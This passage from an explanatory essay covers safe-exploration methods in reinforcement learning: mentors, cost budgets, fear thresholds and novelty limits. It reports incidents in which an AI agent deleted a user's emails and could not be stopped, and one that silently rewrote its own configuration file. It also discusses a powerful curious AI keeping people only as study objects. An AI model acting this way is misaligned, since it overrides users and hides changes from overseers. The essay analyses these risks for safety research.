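### Exploring under a mentor

Cohen and colleagues' alternative, an agent they call Mentee, leaves exploration to a mentor, who may be a person or a trusted program. At each step, the agent estimates how much it would learn about the world and about the mentor's habits if the mentor took over for a while. The more it expects to learn, the more likely it is to hand over control. When it keeps control, it takes the action it considers best. Its initial beliefs have finite entropy, so it can learn only a finite amount, and the probability of a handover falls towards zero. The researchers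 prove that, in the long run, the agent does at least as well as its mentor.

Mentee, an agent that can hand control to a mentor, was tested in a 10 × 10 grid where each cell had a one in five chance of being a trap. An agent that entered a trap lost 30 points at every step from then on. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee earned more than its mentor and more than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee handed control to the mentor in about 7% of its steps.

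The safety guarantee applies only to exploration, and only if the mentor is safe. When the agent acts on its own judgement, it can still misjudge an unfamiliar situation, with disastrous results. Handing control to a mentor has one advantage over asking a person to veto dangerous actions. A mentor might not recognise the danger if the agent attempted a complicated series of actions, but may never take those actions itself, simply because they are unfamiliar.

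### Setting a limit on harm

A designer can also measure harm separately from reward. Each action then has a cost, such as 1 for a collision, and the agent maximises its reward subject to

expected total cost ≤ budget

A budget is stricter than a penalty subtracted from the reward. Suppose a robot hand earns 5 points for finding a new way to grip a cup and loses 1 point for each newton of force above a safe level. If the new grip presses 4 newtons too hard, the hand still gains 1 point. With a budget, no amount of novelty can make up for excessive force.

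The agent doesn't know in advance what an untried action will cost. Many methods with guarantees therefore start from behaviour that is known to be safe and expand outwards. The proof in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (2026) relies on a simple version of this idea, in which the agent may enter a new state only if

lowest plausible safety of a known state − L × distance to the new state ≥ required safety

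where L is the fastest rate at which safety can change with distance. If a robot's current position has a safety score of at least 8, L is 2 per metre and the required score is 5, the robot may move up to 1.5 metres. Every state it visits is then safe, with high probability, for as long as it runs. But if there is a cliff nearby and safety really falls by 6 per metre, the same move could take the robot to a score of −1.

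This rule turns a limit on novelty into a limit on harm by keeping the agent close to what it knows. It works only if the designer has the right value for L, the number that relates distance to danger. No useful value exists for valves that look alike but do different things.

*ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea to whole policies. Its agent gets an intrinsic reward for visiting situations where its world model is uncertain, but it may use only policies that stay within the budget under the worst model that still fits its data. Suppose the budget is 10, and a promising policy would use 6 by the agent's best estimate but 12 in the worst plausible case. The agent can't use that policy yet, so it gathers data with policies it knows are safe. This reduces its uncertainty, and it may use the promising policy once the worst case drops to 10. Curiosity contributes to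 safety here, because an agent that pursued only the task reward might never collect the data needed to learn which other policies are safe.

On two simple tasks, swinging up a pendulum and a pole on a cart, the agent incurred no safety penalties while it learned, though its caution lowered its final reward. A version that relied on its best estimate did incur penalties, as did a curious agent without constraints. For tasks with camera images, As and colleagues first allowed 200,000 steps of practice with no safety limit, because a network with random starting weights can't judge danger. They report far fewer violations after that than with competing methods. The practical version only approximates the one in the proof, and it exceeded its limit once in one of the hardest tasks.

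Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, start instead with a cautious policy, taken from a simulator or from recorded data. Before each action, the agent checks whether

cost so far + worst-case cost if the cautious policy takes over next < budget

If not, the cautious policy takes over at once. When the agent plans inside its world model, the imagined run ends at that point, and the agent gets credit only for what the cautious policy would go on to earn. So it learns to look for better routes that don't trigger the takeover. In a test on a real remote-controlled race car, the agent had to reach a goal behind three tyres. By the end of training, it earned about twice as much reward as the cautious policy, and it stayed within its safety limit throughout.

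The guarantee limits expected cost, so if a fatal crash counts as 1, a budget of 0.01 allows one such crash per hundred episodes on average. Wendl and colleagues leave for future work guarantees about particular dangerous states and learning from a single run without resets, which is the setting of Cohen and colleagues' theorem.

Caution can also put the best solution out of reach. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) points out that safe policies can form disconnected sets, and an agent that uses only safe policies can't move from one set to another. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) addresses overcaution by having the agent explore with an optimistic estimate of cost instead of a pessimistic one. This allows more behaviour but gives up some protection against unexpected harm.

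### Unfamiliarity as a warning

In a driving system called SAGE, novelty makes the car more cautious instead of earning it a reward. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving*, train several world models to predict the next situation and the chance of a safety violation. They combine these predictions into

fear = β × predicted cost + (1 − β) × model uncertainty

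where β sets the balance between the two. Curiosity is the error in predicting the next situation, rescaled here to run from 0 to 1. It determines how much fear the system tolerates:

threshold = highest threshold − curiosity × (highest threshold − lowest threshold)

When fear exceeds the threshold, an expert takes over, which may be a person, a set of rules or another trained policy. Suppose the threshold falls from 0.6 to 0.2 as curiosity rises from 0 to 1, and fear is 0.35. On a familiar road where curiosity is 0.1, the threshold is 0.56, so the car drives on. At a strange junction where curiosity is 0.9, the threshold is 0.24, so the expert takes over. The system then trains on what the expert did.

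Noise, such as a flickering billboard, can attract an agent rewarded for prediction error. It would not attract the car here, but it might cause unnecessary handovers. These take up the expert's time, which is usually safer than driving towards the billboard.

The researchers tested the trained policies on 100 scenes built from recorded traffic. In the original traffic, a standard reinforcement learning agent crashed in 21.2% of scenes, an earlier fear-based agent in 12.4% and SAGE in 8.8%. When the researchers made the other vehicles behave more dangerously, the rates rose to 43.8%, 29.0% and 13.2%. These comparisons don't show how much the adjustable threshold contributed, because SAGE, unlike the standard agent, also learned from an expert. A small ground vehicle using SAGE reached its goal in all 80 trials on four indoor courses. Hu and colleagues describe the system as a practical way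 to reduce risk, not a guarantee of absolute safety.

All these methods depend on something the designer knows or can provide beforehand:

| Method | What restrains exploration | What the designer must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | A mentor does the exploring | A mentor who avoids disasters, and initial beliefs that include the true world |
| *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* | Distance from states known to be safe | A safe starting area and the fastest rate at which safety can change |
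| As and colleagues | The worst plausible cost of each policy | A measure of cost, safe starting policies and limits on how abruptly the world can change |
| Wendl and colleagues | A takeover before the budget runs out | A measure of cost, similar limits on abrupt change and a cautious policy that is safe in every plausible world |
| Hu and colleagues | A takeover when fear exceeds a threshold | A measure of cost, an expert and the range of the threshold |

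### Where a ceiling on novelty helps

Limiting the reward for novelty can still make a penalty for harm more effective. Hu and colleagues calculate how large the penalty for a crash must be to make every path that leads to a crash worth less than every safe path. Suppose we leave out their term for fear, and a car earns between 0 and 1 point per step, rewards lose 1% of their value per step, and the car crashes after ten steps. It can earn at most about 9.6 points before it crashes. The penalty is also discounted over those ten steps, so it must be more than about 10.6 points to outweigh what the car earned.

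Now suppose a designer adds a curiosity bonus that raises the maximum to 10 points a step. The penalty has to be ten times as large. If the bonus has no maximum, no fixed penalty is large enough. Capping the bonus lets the designer make a known harm outweigh anything the agent could gain from curiosity. But the penalty deters only an agent that can foresee the harm. It would not have stopped the agent from opening the twelfth valve, because the first eleven had given it no reason to expect gas.

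### When safety checks expire

These methods require the designer to say what counts as harm, such as a crash. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, argue that this is much harder for open-ended systems, which keep producing things that nobody specified. They adopt a definition in which open-ended output is both novel and learnable, so some later products must always be harder to predict. A system that passes a safety test now may therefore produce something later that the test did not cover. Their example is a system that makes a series of harmless scientific discoveries and then finds a way to make a dangerous biological agent.

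The researchers also describe incidents with OpenClaw, a widely used AI agent. In one, the agent began deleting a user's emails after its memory system had discarded an instruction to ask for confirmation first, and the user could not stop it remotely. In another, an agent scheduled a nightly task that added new instructions to its own configuration file, and people noticed the change in its behaviour only two weeks later. Sheth and colleagues present these cases as early signs, since fully open-ended systems are not yet in wide use. But the incidents are evidence about long-running agents in general rather than about the pursuit of novelty, because a lost instruction could do the same damage in an agent designed for routine office work.

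The argument also needs a link between unpredictability and danger. A program that writes ever stranger poems can meet the novelty condition without harming anyone. Sheth and colleagues acknowledge that the definition of open-endedness does not by itself imply that a system will drift from human values. The learnability condition even helps reviewers, because it means their predictions improve if they keep watching. The argument therefore supports continuous review more strongly than it supports the view that nobody can make open-ended systems safe.

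They recommend continuous review and novelty budgets, among other measures. A novelty budget limits how quickly a system's products can change, or how much each can differ from the one before, so that reviewers can keep up. This uses bounded novelty directly for safety, but most of the protection comes from the reviewers, because many small changes can add up to a large one if nobody is checking.

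Sheth and colleagues agree with critics that open-ended methods can improve safety by generating unusual attacks for testing other systems, but reply that the same methods can also produce failures that are harder to predict. Other critics worry that restrictions would be ineffective or would remove the benefits of open-ended search. The researchers answer that they want safety analysis before deployment, not broad limits on development, and that art and games can tolerate more free exploration than robotics or drug discovery.

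### Would a curious AI protect people?

One could also argue that curiosity would itself make a powerful AI safe. People write books, invent things and surprise one another, so an AI whose main goal was to learn would have a reason to keep them alive as a source of information it could not replace. This gives curiosity some advantage over a goal such as producing as much steel as possible, which provides no reason to preserve anything for study.

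Yudkowsky objected to Schmidhuber's proposal because an AI could earn more reward from an encryption device than from science or art. The same objection applies here. Curiosity would protect people only if studying them earned the AI more reward than anything else it could do with the same space and energy. Rewarding exact information gain over a fixed list of hypotheses would rule out the encryption device, but once the AI had learned all it could about people, it would earn nothing more by keeping them.

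An AI could be interested in people without caring about their welfare. Biologists learn a lot from dissecting animals, and an AI might learn more about human behaviour from a famine than from an ordinary year. An AI that kept people only to study them would not need to keep all of them or leave them free.
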